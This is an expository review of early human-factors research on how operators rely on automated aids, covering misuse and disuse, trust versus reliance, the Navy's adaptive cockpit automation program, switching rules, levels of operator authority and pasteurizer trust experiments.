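# When operators rely on automated aids: findings from early adaptive automation research

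## Operators, automated aids and the terms used for reliance

Human factors research studies how people work with machines, and a recurring question is how a person's job changes when a machine takes over part of it. For example, an autopilot holds a course that a pilot used to hold by hand, and a plant computer steadies a process that a worker used to adjust with valves. The operator, the person responsible for the partly automated system, must then decide when to let the machine do the work, when to check it, and when to switch it off. The US Navy and NASA funded many of the experiments on these decisions from about 1990.

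As a rule of thumb, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, count a device as automation if it does all or part of a function the pilot used to do. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, included cockpit alarms because they do some of the watching the crew would otherwise do. By the same reasoning, a program that only gives advice is an automated aid, even though it doesn't steer anything.

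### From controller to supervisor

Many long-range aircraft carried gyroscopic autopilots by the start of the Second World War, but these did little beyond keeping the aircraft stable. Electronic systems of the 1960s could land an airliner. By the 1980s the newest airliners could follow a planned route vertically as well as horizontally while saving fuel. Saving fuel was a strong motive. Wiener and Curry cite an analysis showing that a 3% fuel saving could have raised one large US airline's profits by 23%.

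The pilot's work changed with the equipment. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, called the new arrangement supervisory control, in which a person controls a physical process through a computer. Process plants changed in the same way. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must usually still watch that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

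Both duties looked harder than designers had assumed. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. Operators face the same conditions when they monitor a system that rarely fails. Wiener and Curry suspected that middling reliability might be the worst case, because operators stay alert when a machine fails often and need to watch it little when it hardly ever fails, but trust a machine in between more than they should. They offered this as a plausible guess, without data.

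In fighter aircraft, the need to monitor automation could cancel its benefit. The engineer McDaniel, quoted in the theory report by Parasuraman and colleagues, argued that a pilot who is monitoring an automated critical function can step in about one second after it fails, while a pilot busy with something else needs several seconds, which may be too long to save the aircraft. The pilot therefore cannot safely look away, so the automation frees no attention for other work.

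Operators who take over also need to know what state the system is in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failed computer doesn't have that time. Manual skill also fades, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect and set the process swinging when the plant most needs steady control. Airline training staff told Wiener and Curry of the same loss in copilots who moved from highly automated wide-body jets to older aircraft, and many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to keep in practice. The concern rested on instructors' accounts, however, and at that date Wiener and Curry knew of no specific accident in which investigators had named lost flying skill as a contributing factor.

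### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted these problems into four categories that most later work adopted. They include *use*, the operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off; *misuse*, relying on automation too much, which leads to missed failures and biased decisions; and *disuse*, neglecting automation that would have helped. They attributed disuse mostly to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and when it is very rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

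The fourth category, *abuse*, occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation does not perform, much as Bainbridge had described. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame operators for choices that designers or managers led them to make.

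*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) judges too much and too little reliance by comparison with a rational operator, who relies on an aid when doing so gives the larger expected gain or the smaller expected loss. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when one's own judgement would do better.

Suppose a person judges correctly 70% of the time, an aid judges correctly 80% of the time, and all errors are equally serious. Ignoring the aid is then disuse, because working alone produces 30 errors in a hundred cases and following the aid produces 20. For a person who is right 90% of the time, deferring to the same aid is misuse, because it doubles the errors from 10 to 20.

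Errors are seldom equally serious, though, and when they aren't, ignoring the more accurate aid can be the better choice. Suppose that 50 of 100 inspections involve a real fault. The person, who is 70% accurate, misses 5 faults and raises 25 false alarms, while the aid, which is 80% accurate, misses 15 faults and raises 5 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed fault as *c* units, the person's loss is 5*c* + 25 and the aid's is 15*c* + 5. These are equal at *c* = 2, so the person is right to ignore the aid whenever a missed fault is more than twice as serious as a false alarm.

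Averages can also mislead because accuracy varies from case to case. An operator who is right 70% of the time overall may be right almost always on the easy cases, and overruling the aid only on those is not a mistake. The period measured matters too. A pilot who hand-flies a quiet leg may fly it slightly worse than the autopilot would have, but the practice may help in an emergency a month later. Because the test concerns what the operator could expect, a single bad outcome is not enough to show misuse, as when an operator follows an excellent aid on the one day it errs.

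Some behaviour still fails the test fairly plainly. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Moes and others in which college students learned after 200 trials that their aid had made half as many errors as they had. When the students were offered the aid's decisions, 67% chose to ignore them.

In this literature, to *override* automation is to cancel or overrule what it is doing or advising. *Compliance* is acting when an alarm or aid signals; its counterpart is not acting because the alarm is silent. An operator can do one without the other, as when a pilot tired of false alarms stops responding to the alarm but still assumes nothing is wrong when it is silent.

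*Complacency* means watching an automated task too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. Researchers usually infer it from a low detection rate, but others dispute this because a busy operator who divides attention sensibly among several tasks will also miss some failures. *Automation bias* concerns judgement more than watching. The operator relies on the aid's output instead of checking the evidence, and so misses problems the aid does not report or follows its wrong advice when other instruments contradict it.

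### Why reliance is not the same as trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust from reliance, a distinction missing from everyday speech and some of the early research. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means letting the automation act or decide instead of doing or checking the task oneself.

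Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance. An operator's beliefs about the machine shape their trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may also hand a task to a machine they distrust because nobody else is free to do it. Workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that the current tasks demand, therefore affects reliance independently of trust. So does self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand.

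Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales and reliance by recording what people do with the controls, so a high trust score is weak evidence that an operator will leave the machine on. Reliance can also be partial, as Lee and See concede, although they treat it as all or nothing for convenience. Real systems have many modes, and an operator can accept some of a machine's work while checking the rest. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

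### The Navy's program on adaptive automation

Most automation of the 1980s was *static*, meaning that its designers fixed in advance which tasks belonged to the machine and which to the person. Some researchers suspected that this caused much of the trouble, and they proposed *adaptive automation*, in which the division of tasks changes during operation and the machine partly controls the change. For example, a pilot might control a process by hand while the workload is moderate, and the computer might take over at the peak and return control afterwards. Advocates hoped this would even out the workload and keep the pilot practised and aware. Adaptive automation depends on *invocation*, the event or rule that switches an automated function on or off. Proposed triggers ranged from fixed mission events to measurements of the pilot's brain activity.

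William Rouse, who proposed the idea in the 1970s, recalled that pilots' first comments ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots positive but still conservative.

The idea lacked experiments, according to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history written by several of the people involved. The Navy paid for them through a program called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC). The history says the program started in 1980, which is probably a mistake. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) presents work from the program's third and fourth years, so the program more likely began around 1989 or 1990. The researchers came from the Catholic University of America in Washington, the University of Minnesota and the Navy's aircraft laboratory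 at Warminster, Pennsylvania.

Morrison lists six main aims for the program. It was meant to identify the critical questions about human performance, find ways to measure that performance, and test whether adaptive automation brought the promised benefits. It was also meant to produce design principles for tactical cockpits, find out whether aircrew would accept the technology, and pass the results on to engineers and pilots.

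In the program's theory report, dated July 1990 and issued in 1992, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues acknowledged that design advice still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and on opinion drawn from experience with earlier systems. Nobody had yet shown reliably, in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, that adaptive automation worked.

The few existing experiments on static automation did not agree either. Wickens and Kessel found in 1981 that people noticed a change in a tracking system more slowly when they only watched it than when they also steered it. Using a task of sorting customers into queues, Fuld, Liu and Wickens later found that the watchers did better. Their result has a weakness, because each watcher saw a replay of their own earlier session and may have recognised the hard cases.

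### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The program needed a standard task to make its experiments comparable, and it adapted one from NASA. Comstock and Arnegard (1992) describe a desktop computer simulation of activities like those of a flight crew in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*. The battery, or MAT, gives the experimenter close control over events and does not require trained pilots. In a separate account of its design, Arnegard explains that the tasks had to vary in difficulty over a session and allow different strategies.

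Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, rewrote the software so that a script could automate three of the tasks, singly or together. A participant who does all three by hand has the following to attend to at once:

- **Tracking.** A circle representing the aircraft drifts about a window, and the participant uses a joystick to keep it inside a central rectangle. The score is the average size of the deviation (the root mean square error). Under automation the software holds the circle near the centre.
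- **System monitoring.** Four gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines. Their pointers normally hover around the middle. When one shifts away, the participant must press the matching key within 10 seconds, and the experimenter records detections, false alarms and reaction times. Under automation the software corrects the fault after 4 seconds.
- **Fuel management.** Two main tanks each lose 800 gallons a minute, and the participant switches eight pumps on and off to keep both at 2,500 gallons. Pumps sometimes fail. The score is the deviation from the target level. The automated version imitates two laboratory staff members with more than 30 hours of practice each.

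A fourth task, answering radio calls addressed to one's own aircraft, had no automated mode. Much of the later research depends on the experimenter's ability to script failures of the automation in the monitoring task, in which a pointer goes out of range and the software leaves it there. The automation's reliability is the percentage of faults it corrects, which the experimenter sets exactly.

The three tasks must also compete for attention, because otherwise sharing them with a computer would not relieve the operator. A first experiment with eight people indicated that they do, since performance on each task fell as participants went from one task to two and from two to three. Fuel management suffered least, probably because individuals differed so much in how they handled it. The researchers deliberately favoured experimental control over realism when they chose the task battery, at least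 for the early studies.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory like that in the 1990 report can explain why a design should help and define what would count as failure, but it cannot show that real operators will behave as assumed.

An experiment can show cause because the researcher changes one thing and compares the results. Known error rates also allow the researcher to calculate whether a given act of reliance was misuse. However, according to the theory report, automating a function changes the nature of the operator's job. Manual and automated conditions therefore differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which difference caused a result. In addition, MAT participants were often not pilots, and no aircraft was at risk.

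Researchers can use surveys to ask working operators for their reasons, but the answers depend on memory and candour. Records of use show what operators did, but researchers have to infer why. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The example doesn't show whether the operators were bored, proud of their skill or right to distrust the controller.

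An accident report can show that a particular failure happens to trained people when the stakes are high, which a laboratory study cannot. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because nobody writes a report on the thousands of flights where the same reliance on the same device went well. Causes are also hard to determine. Wiener and Curry, working from brief incident reports, could not tell how much of the fault lay in the hardware, how much in the crew's setup of it and how much in what the crew expected it to do. Bainbridge adds that people report some kinds of error more readily than others, so the reports are a biased sample even of failures.

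## Theory: how an adaptive system decides who does a task

### Rouse's queue with two servers

An airliner pilot in the 1970s steered the aircraft while monitoring its engines, fuel, electrical supply and other subsystems, any of which might need attention at any moment. William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, proposed that a computer able to do some of the pilot's tasks should share them, and that the split should change with the situation. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) describes this arrangement using queueing theory, the mathematics of customers waiting for service. The customers are events that need action, and the pilot and the computer are two servers with different abilities, both of which make mistakes.

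A fixed division of tasks between pilot and computer can waste capacity. If the computer handles only fuel and electrical faults, it sits idle while three engine faults wait for the pilot. In Rouse's earlier simulations, the whole system did better when the computer adapted its strategy to the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer itself. In 1977 he based the division of tasks on the operator's moment-to-moment workload, and Parasuraman and colleagues credit him with the first such scheme.

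When a pilot and computer share tasks, both may attempt the same one. In Rouse's simulations, these conflicts became rarer as the two exchanged more information about their current and planned actions. A status light can show the pilot what the computer is doing. Getting information from the pilot is harder, since a pilot who had to report every intention might spend more time reporting than working. Rouse and colleagues concluded that the computer needs a model of how people notice events and divide their attention, so that it can infer what the pilot is about to do.

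The program also needs a rule for when to step in. Queueing theorists had already worked out when to open and close a service counter if each opening and closing costs something. Under fairly general assumptions the cheapest policy has two numbers: open when more than *M* customers are waiting, and close when *m* or fewer remain. Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, adapted this policy to the cockpit in 1978. Their program weights each waiting event by its importance and adds up the weights:

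*N* = *c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*n*ₖ

Here *n*₁ is the number of events waiting in subsystem 1, *c*₁ is the cost of leaving one of them waiting, and so on for all *k* subsystems. The aid turns on when a new event raises *N* above *M* and turns off when *N* falls below *m*.

To find a suitable *M*, Chu and Rouse simulated six equally important subsystems and a pilot who was busy about 70% of the time. With an autopilot steering, a suitable *M* was 7 when events came slowly and 3 when they came twice as fast. With the pilot steering by hand, the values were 3 and 1. The more the pilot already has to do, the shorter the queue at which the computer should step in. The rule uses the amount of outstanding work as an indirect measure of the pilot's condition.

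By 1990 engineers and psychologists had proposed many other triggers, and Parasuraman and colleagues sorted them into four methods.

### Critical events

The simplest method applies a prewritten if-then rule to a mission event. For example, when a fighter begins a "pop-up" attack, climbing suddenly from low altitude to release its weapons, the system might take over all the aircraft's defensive measures. The method counts as adaptive because the automation stays off if the event never happens. It requires no measurement of the pilot, and planners can fit the rules to current tactics and settle difficult decisions before the fighting starts.

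Michael Barnes and Jeff Grossman described three versions in a 1985 Navy report on electronic warfare. Under *emergency logic*, the system carries out the whole response without the pilot, for example when it detects a surface-to-air missile inside a critical range. Under *executive logic*, it performs all the steps leading up to a decision but leaves the decision to the pilot. Under *automated display logic*, it takes over the less important display work before a demanding event so the pilot can concentrate on what matters most.

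Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, already worked in a similar way. The ship's commander chose a small set of rules for the current situation. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a set range, and the operator still pressed the fire button. In another, meant for attacks that left no time for a human response, the system operated the ship's defences by itself.

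The weakness is that the rule works the same way whether the pilot is coping easily or swamped. Automated display logic is based on the assumption that the event will always overload the pilot. Rules can also interact unexpectedly, so planners keep them few and simple enough to understand, which limits the situations they can cover.

### Measured workload or performance

A system that measures workload can respond to the individual. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the same tasks may use all of an average pilot's capacity but leave a superior pilot with some to spare. Static automation designed for the average pilot then needlessly takes work away from the better one. Workload also rises and falls within a flight, so an aid may be essential at one moment and unnecessary a few minutes later.

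The system updates a workload index every few seconds or minutes, and the rule compares it with a desired range. To keep workload near an optimum, the system should take tasks away when the operator has too much to do and hand them back when the operator has too little. The most reliable measures in 1990 used a secondary task, a small extra job such as responding to a tone. Slow responses indicate that the main work is using up the person's capacity. It was harder to find a measure that followed momentary changes and also suited a cockpit.

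A useful index must also be *diagnostic*, meaning it shows which mental capacity is overloaded. A pilot who can't take in any more from the displays may still be able to handle spoken messages. A single overall score could trigger an aid that relieves the wrong capacity or that the pilot doesn't need. Researchers had made less progress on diagnosticity than on sensitivity.

Performance is easier to measure than workload. The system can count errors and step in when there are too many. But Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, cites psychologist Mark Scerbo's objection that such a system is entirely reactive, because it helps only after the operator has begun to fail. Good performance can also hide strain, since pilots may keep their scores up through great effort while neglecting minor tasks, until one more small demand is too much. For this reason,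 Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the system to adapt to workload and to use performance at most as one way to estimate it.

In 1988, Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell tried to account for how operators manage their own workload by planning ahead, reordering tasks and putting some off. In their model, workload depends jointly on how far the operator feels from the goal, how much time it takes to reach it, and how much effort that requires in the time available. The system would estimate how far the workload is from its optimum and then identify which mental capacities are under strain. It could then reassign parts of the task, restructure it or redefine it.

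### One threshold or two

An adaptive system needs a good switching rule even if its workload index is perfect. Suppose the index gives eight readings in a row, and the aid is off at the first reading.

| Reading | 68 | 72 | 69 | 73 | 68 | 76 | 71 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 70 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| On above 75, off below 55 | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | off |

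The aid switches six times with one threshold and twice with two. Most of the six switches are caused by differences of three or four points, which may be only measurement noise. With two thresholds, the aid stays as it is between 55 and 75, so it stays off at a reading of 73 but stays on at a later reading of 71. In their list of design options, Parasuraman and colleagues drew a related distinction between a simple workload "red line" and a threshold that takes account of recent workload.

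The steadier rule has two drawbacks. It gives no help at 72 or 73, and once the aid is on, the operator may wait a long time to get the task back.

For simplicity, the table also leaves out the aid's effect on the readings. An effective aid lowers the workload, which can cause switching even when the index has no noise. Suppose the job produces a steady reading of 76 by hand and 66 with the aid on. With a single threshold at 70, the aid comes on, the reading drops to 66, the aid goes off, the reading returns to 76, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. The two-threshold rule leaves the aid on at 66, but it would also fail if a more powerful aid lowered the reading to 50. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be wide enough for both the noise in the index and the drop in the reading that the aid causes.

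### Bodily signals

An operator who supervises automation may think a lot but hardly touch the controls. Measures of behaviour then give the system very little information, but the heart, eyes and brain produce signals all the time. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA funded work on a "biocybernetic" channel between pilot and aircraft that would use these signals.

Parasuraman and colleagues described how such a system might work. Researchers first record a profile of each pilot, showing which signals go with states such as high workload or reduced alertness. In flight, the system compares incoming signals with the profile and passes its estimate of the pilot's state to a second program, which decides whether to change the division of tasks. Hancock and colleagues described a later version in which a statistical classifier combines several signals. Researchers train it on recordings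 from the same operator or a group of similar people.

The leading candidates in 1990 were two brief changes in the brain's electrical activity after an event. The N100, about a tenth of a second after the event, reflects early attention. The P300 comes later and mainly reflects perception and thinking rather than the preparation of a response. It is useful alongside reaction time because a slow reaction might come from slow thinking or a slow response, and a change in the P300 points to the thinking. Variation in heart rate is measured with simpler equipment but has more possible causes, so it is less informative about what is overloaded.

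These signals are hard to interpret on their own. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any situation, but a P300 of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without knowing the conditions of the task and the recording. Engineers would also have to obtain clean signals in a noisy cockpit, and from single events instead of averages over many. Pilots might dislike or distrust the sensors, and help at the wrong moment can interrupt the operator and add to the load. Parasuraman and colleagues judged that the method needed a great deal of development before anyone could seriously consider it for aircraft, although NASA researchers later ran laboratory tasks in which brain signals triggered changes in automation.

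### Models of the operator

A system can calculate what the pilot is probably doing or will soon be unable to do, instead of measuring the pilot. It bases this calculation on the tasks at hand, the state of the aircraft and the pilot's recent actions. The system steps in when a model predicts overload or a drop in performance, so it could in principle act before anything goes wrong. Designers can build the model in advance and put it into an expert system, a program that applies stored rules.

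Some models infer what an operator intends by matching the operator's actions to scripts, which are stored sequences of typical actions. If a pilot slows down, lowers the flaps and contacts the tower, the actions match a script for landing, and the program could bring up the landing checklist. Early versions assumed that people's only goals are those their tasks impose. Norman Geddes dropped that assumption in 1985, but Parasuraman and colleagues doubted that scripts could cover everything a fighter pilot might intend.

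Other models are mathematical. Walden and Rouse modelled the pilot as a single server whose flying task interrupts all other work, and the model predicted fairly well how long subsystem faults would wait. In their experiment, faults waited longer when the pilot had to steer, but harder routes did not lengthen the wait further. A designer would have been wrong, in that case, to assume that harder routes call for more help. Such models require complicated calculations even for simple tasks, and adjusting them takes an expert.

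A third group came from psychology. Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that people have several limited mental resources rather than a single general one. Tasks may differ in whether they use sight or hearing, whether they involve words or spatial relations, whether the response is manual or spoken, and whether they place demands on thinking or responding. Two tasks interfere if together they need more of the same resource than the person has. Under the resulting rule, the system automates a task when adding it to the person's other tasks would exceed the limit of a particular resource.

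All these methods are only as good as the theory behind them, and a complex job may need several models at once. Combat adds a difficulty that Barrett and Donnell raised in 1989. An enemy uses deception and new technology to be as unpredictable as possible, so a program that reasons from fixed rules may break down exactly when the pilot needs it. Barrett and Donnell preferred to have the human assess the situation and the machine do the computation.

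### Hybrids

Because the methods have different weaknesses, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested combining them. For example, an aid could become available when an attack starts but turn on only if measured workload is high. A pilot who is coping would then keep the task, and a stray high reading in quiet flight would not turn on the aid.

Chu and Rouse had already built something like a hybrid. Their program counted waiting events, and they chose the threshold using a model of the pilot. In one version, an autopilot failure also lowered the threshold from 3 to 1 for as long as the pilot had to steer by hand. This is critical-event logic, although the term did not yet exist. In a small test with eight students, this version shortened waiting times more than a fixed threshold did.

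### Whether the system acts or asks

A trigger determines when a change is due, but not whether the operator must approve it. In 1988, McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* ranked the possible arrangements by how much authority the operator delegates.

| Level | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Total | The function runs with no monitoring or action by the operator, who can still disable it |
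| 9 | Monitored | The operator can watch, stop and restart the function but not alter it |
| 8 | Adjustable | The operator can change settings while the function runs |
| 7 | Optional consent | The system displays an action, waits a fixed time and then acts unless the operator overrides it |
| 6 | Consent | The system displays an action and waits indefinitely for a "go" |
| 5 | Optional path | The system lists options and waits for a choice |
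| 4 | Informed | The system stops and waits for data it needs |
| 3 | Reprogrammable | The function runs until the operator interrupts and changes it |
| 2 | Operator aiding | The system supplies information or suggestions but takes no action |
| 1 | Operator amplification | The system strengthens the operator's own control input |
| 0 | None | The operator controls the function continuously |

The order of the levels isn't entirely consistent, because level 3 automation keeps going unless someone interrupts it, while the supposedly more independent levels 4 to 6 all stop and wait. The scale also describes an arrangement at one moment, but an adaptive system might move between several levels during a flight. Parasuraman and colleagues summarised level 9 as automation that the pilot can watch but not change. This summary omits the pilot's power to stop the automation, which McDaniel regarded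 as essential at every level because the pilot is legally in command.

Levels 6 and 7 differ mainly in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the system proposes to release decoys against a missile while the pilot is struggling to recover from a steep turn. At level 6, the decoys stay on board until the pilot says "go", which may be too late. At level 7, the system releases them after the delay, even if the warning was false and the pilot had no time to cancel. Level 7 is therefore safer only when failing to act is more dangerous than acting wrongly. Chu and Rouse's cockpit worked roughly like level 7. A symbol flashed for four seconds before the computer took on a subsystem, and the pilot could claim the task in that time.

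Most designers of the late 1980s favoured asking for the pilot's consent, except in immediate danger, partly because they expected pilots to reject anything else. But adaptive automation offers help when the pilot is overloaded, and a request for consent is one more thing to read and answer. Prinzel quotes Rouse's view in 1988 that the aid would often have to start the change itself, since the person who needs it already has too much to do. Charles Billings and David Woods took the opposite view in 1994, calling self-adapting automation "a potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need to answer for the safety of a flight. The disagreement is partly about how much effort it takes a busy pilot to respond to a request for consent. Measuring that effort would not settle it, because the disagreement is also about responsibility.

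### Handing over all of a task, part of it or a different form of it

Most of the proposals so far treat a task as something that either the person or the machine does. Morrison set out a broader scheme for the Navy program, in which automation can change the operator's work by three strategies:

- **Allocation** moves a whole task. In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the software might take over tracking completely.
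- **Partition** moves some parts of a task. The software might watch for failed fuel pumps while the person decides how to reroute the fuel.
- **Transformation** leaves the task with the operator but changes the demands it makes, for instance by replacing a manual control with a spoken command.

Transformation is easiest to understand through Wickens's theory. A spoken command frees a pilot's hands, though the pilot still has as many things to do. It would help a pilot who is steering but could hinder one who is talking on the radio.

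The scheme also separates tasks by the kind of decision they require. In a *stable* task, a signal always has the same meaning and requires the same response, as when a gauge goes out of range and the operator presses the matching key. In a *dynamic* task, the meaning depends on what happened before. A falling fuel level may mean that a pump has failed or that someone deliberately shut it off earlier. The difference probably matters most when the machine returns a task to the operator, who can resume watching gauges by looking at them but needs to know what the computer has been doing with the fuel system before taking it back.

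The trigger can be either critical events or measured human performance, and combining this choice with these distinctions produces twelve combinations. Morrison and his co-workers marked whether the data for each combination pointed to a benefit, a harm or mixed results, or whether they had little or no data. They expected the effects to depend on the combination. If they were right, a single experiment can't show that adaptive automation works in general.

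### What the theories predicted

The theories predict different effects when a task passes between the person and the automation. In Wickens's theory, interference depends on the tasks the person is currently doing. When a task returns to manual control, performance should therefore be as good as before, provided the current tasks don't demand more of a shared resource than is available. Automating a task should improve performance on another task if the two compete for the same resource, but should help little if they use separate ones.

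Tim Shallice's theory of attention suggests that changing who does a task can itself do harm. Shallice held that practised actions are controlled by *schemas*, stored routines that need little attention once triggered. A slower supervisory system takes over when an action is new, difficult or dangerous. With practice, a person can also form a larger schema that coordinates two demanding tasks, so that they may stop interfering with each other.

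From this, Parasuraman and colleagues derived two predictions about timing. After a very long period of automation, the operator may need time to retrieve and rebuild the schema for doing everything by hand, so performance should drop temporarily after the task returns. This differs from the gradual fading of manual skill over months that worried Bainbridge. If the system switches back and forth rapidly, the operator may never form the schema properly, so performance should also suffer.

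These predictions imply a tradeoff in setting the two workload thresholds. Setting them far apart prevents rapid switching but tends to produce long periods of automation, while setting them close together tends to shorten those periods but allows rapid switching. An intermediate cycle length should avoid both kinds of harm, but the theory did not specify one, and Morrison noted that what counts as a long or short cycle depends on the task.

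In 1990 the prediction about interference had the most support, because Wickens had developed his theory from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. Nobody had tested whether a system that chose tasks by this rule would help pilots in a cockpit. Both predictions about timing were untested, although experiments were under way. The broader benefits that advocates hoped for, which went well beyond the shorter queues in Chu and Rouse's test, were also untested. Parasuraman and colleagues found almost no studies comparing ways to train people for adaptive systems. In 2013, Hancock and colleagues still listed how different methods of adaptation compare as an unresolved question.

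## Experiments on choosing between manual and automatic control

In an adaptive system, the machine helps determine when a task passes between the operator and the automation. Psychologists also studied a simpler arrangement in which only the participant could switch the automation on or off, so the record of switching shows the participant's own choices.

### The simulated pasteurization plant

The best-known experiments of this kind used a computer simulation of a pasteurization plant, which heats milk or juice to kill germs. The psychologist Neville Moray ran them with Muir and with John Lee. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe a version that processes orange juice. The operator sets the juice and steam pumps and the heater, and tries to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or leaving it so cool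 that it has to go through again. The simulation includes time lags and feedback loops, so it takes a while to see what an adjustment has done.

In Lee and Moray's experiment, published in 1992, the plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

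A faulty pump kept running but delivered the wrong amount. According to Raeth and Reising (1998), the error varied randomly around an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. Lee and Moray reviewed their US Air Force report, *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*.

### How trust fell and recovered

Trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly and fell sharply after the faults. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising reproduce. With its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

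*T*ₜ = 0.57 *T*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062 *P*ₜ − 0.013 *P*ₜ₋₁ − 0.74 *F*ₜ + 0.296 *F*ₜ₋₁

*T* is trust on the ten-point scale, and *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of the fault, coded as 0 for no fault and from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error. The subscript *t* marks the current trial, and *t*−1 marks the previous one.

If a 35% fault lasts for one trial and the operator keeps performance unchanged, the equation predicts that trust will be about 3.0 points lower on that trial than it would have been without the fault, 0.5 points lower on the next and 0.3 points lower on the one after. If the fault continues, the loss grows to 3.5 points on the second trial and 3.8 on the third, and levels off at about 4.1. Trust therefore does most of its falling or recovering on the first trial after a fault begins or ends, and the rest takes several more trials.

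In this example, the fault lowers trust even though production doesn't suffer. Muir and Moray found something similar in two experiments with a pasteurizer, published in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced that trust significantly, even when the incompetence had no effect on the plant's overall performance. An operator who switches off a controller because of a harmless flaw may get worse results, which would be disuse.

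Yang and colleagues measured these changes in more detail with a different task. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures, then tested their memory of them over 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, gave a final answer and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A success raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong, and a failure lowered it more when the final answer was wrong. Participants therefore judged the aid partly by how well they could do without it.

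### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who doesn't fully trust an automatic pump may still leave it on if they have even less confidence in their ability to control the pump by hand. In a second pasteurizer experiment, John Lee asked operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control. Operators tended to use a controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

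Lee and Moray published a model of these choices in 1994. If the operator's general bias and its weight are combined in a single term, *b*, the model is:

*A*ₜ = φ*A*ₜ₋₁ + *w*(*T*ₜ − *S*ₜ) + *b* + *e*ₜ

*A* is the percentage of the work the operator gives to the automation, *T* is trust and *S* is self-confidence, here on scales from 0 to 100. φ (phi) is how strongly present use depends on previous use, and *w* is the weight of the difference between trust and self-confidence. The bias *b* is the operator's general leaning towards automation, and *e* represents random influences.

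Suppose φ is 0.5, *w* is 1 and there are no random influences. Two operators have the same trust and self-confidence, but one has a bias of 20 and the other a bias of 30. Their use of the automation is stable until a fault lowers their trust from 70 to 40 for two trials.

| Trial | Trust | Self-confidence | Use with a bias of 20 | Use with a bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 80% | 100% |
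| 2 | 40 | 50 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 35% | 55% |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 58% | 78% |
| 5 | 70 | 50 | 69% | 89% |

On trial 2, the first operator uses the automation for 50% of the work: half the previous 80%, minus 10 for the difference between trust and self-confidence, plus the bias of 20. Both operators now trust themselves more than the machine, but they still give it half or more of the work because they used it heavily before. On trial 4, their trust is back to 70, but they still use the automation less than they originally did. The second operator always uses it more than the first, even though both would give identical answers on the rating scales.

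The model's central comparison resembles the one Dzindolet and colleagues' rational operator makes, but it uses beliefs instead of actual error rates. Someone who applies it consistently can still misuse the automation because they overrate the machine or underrate themselves.

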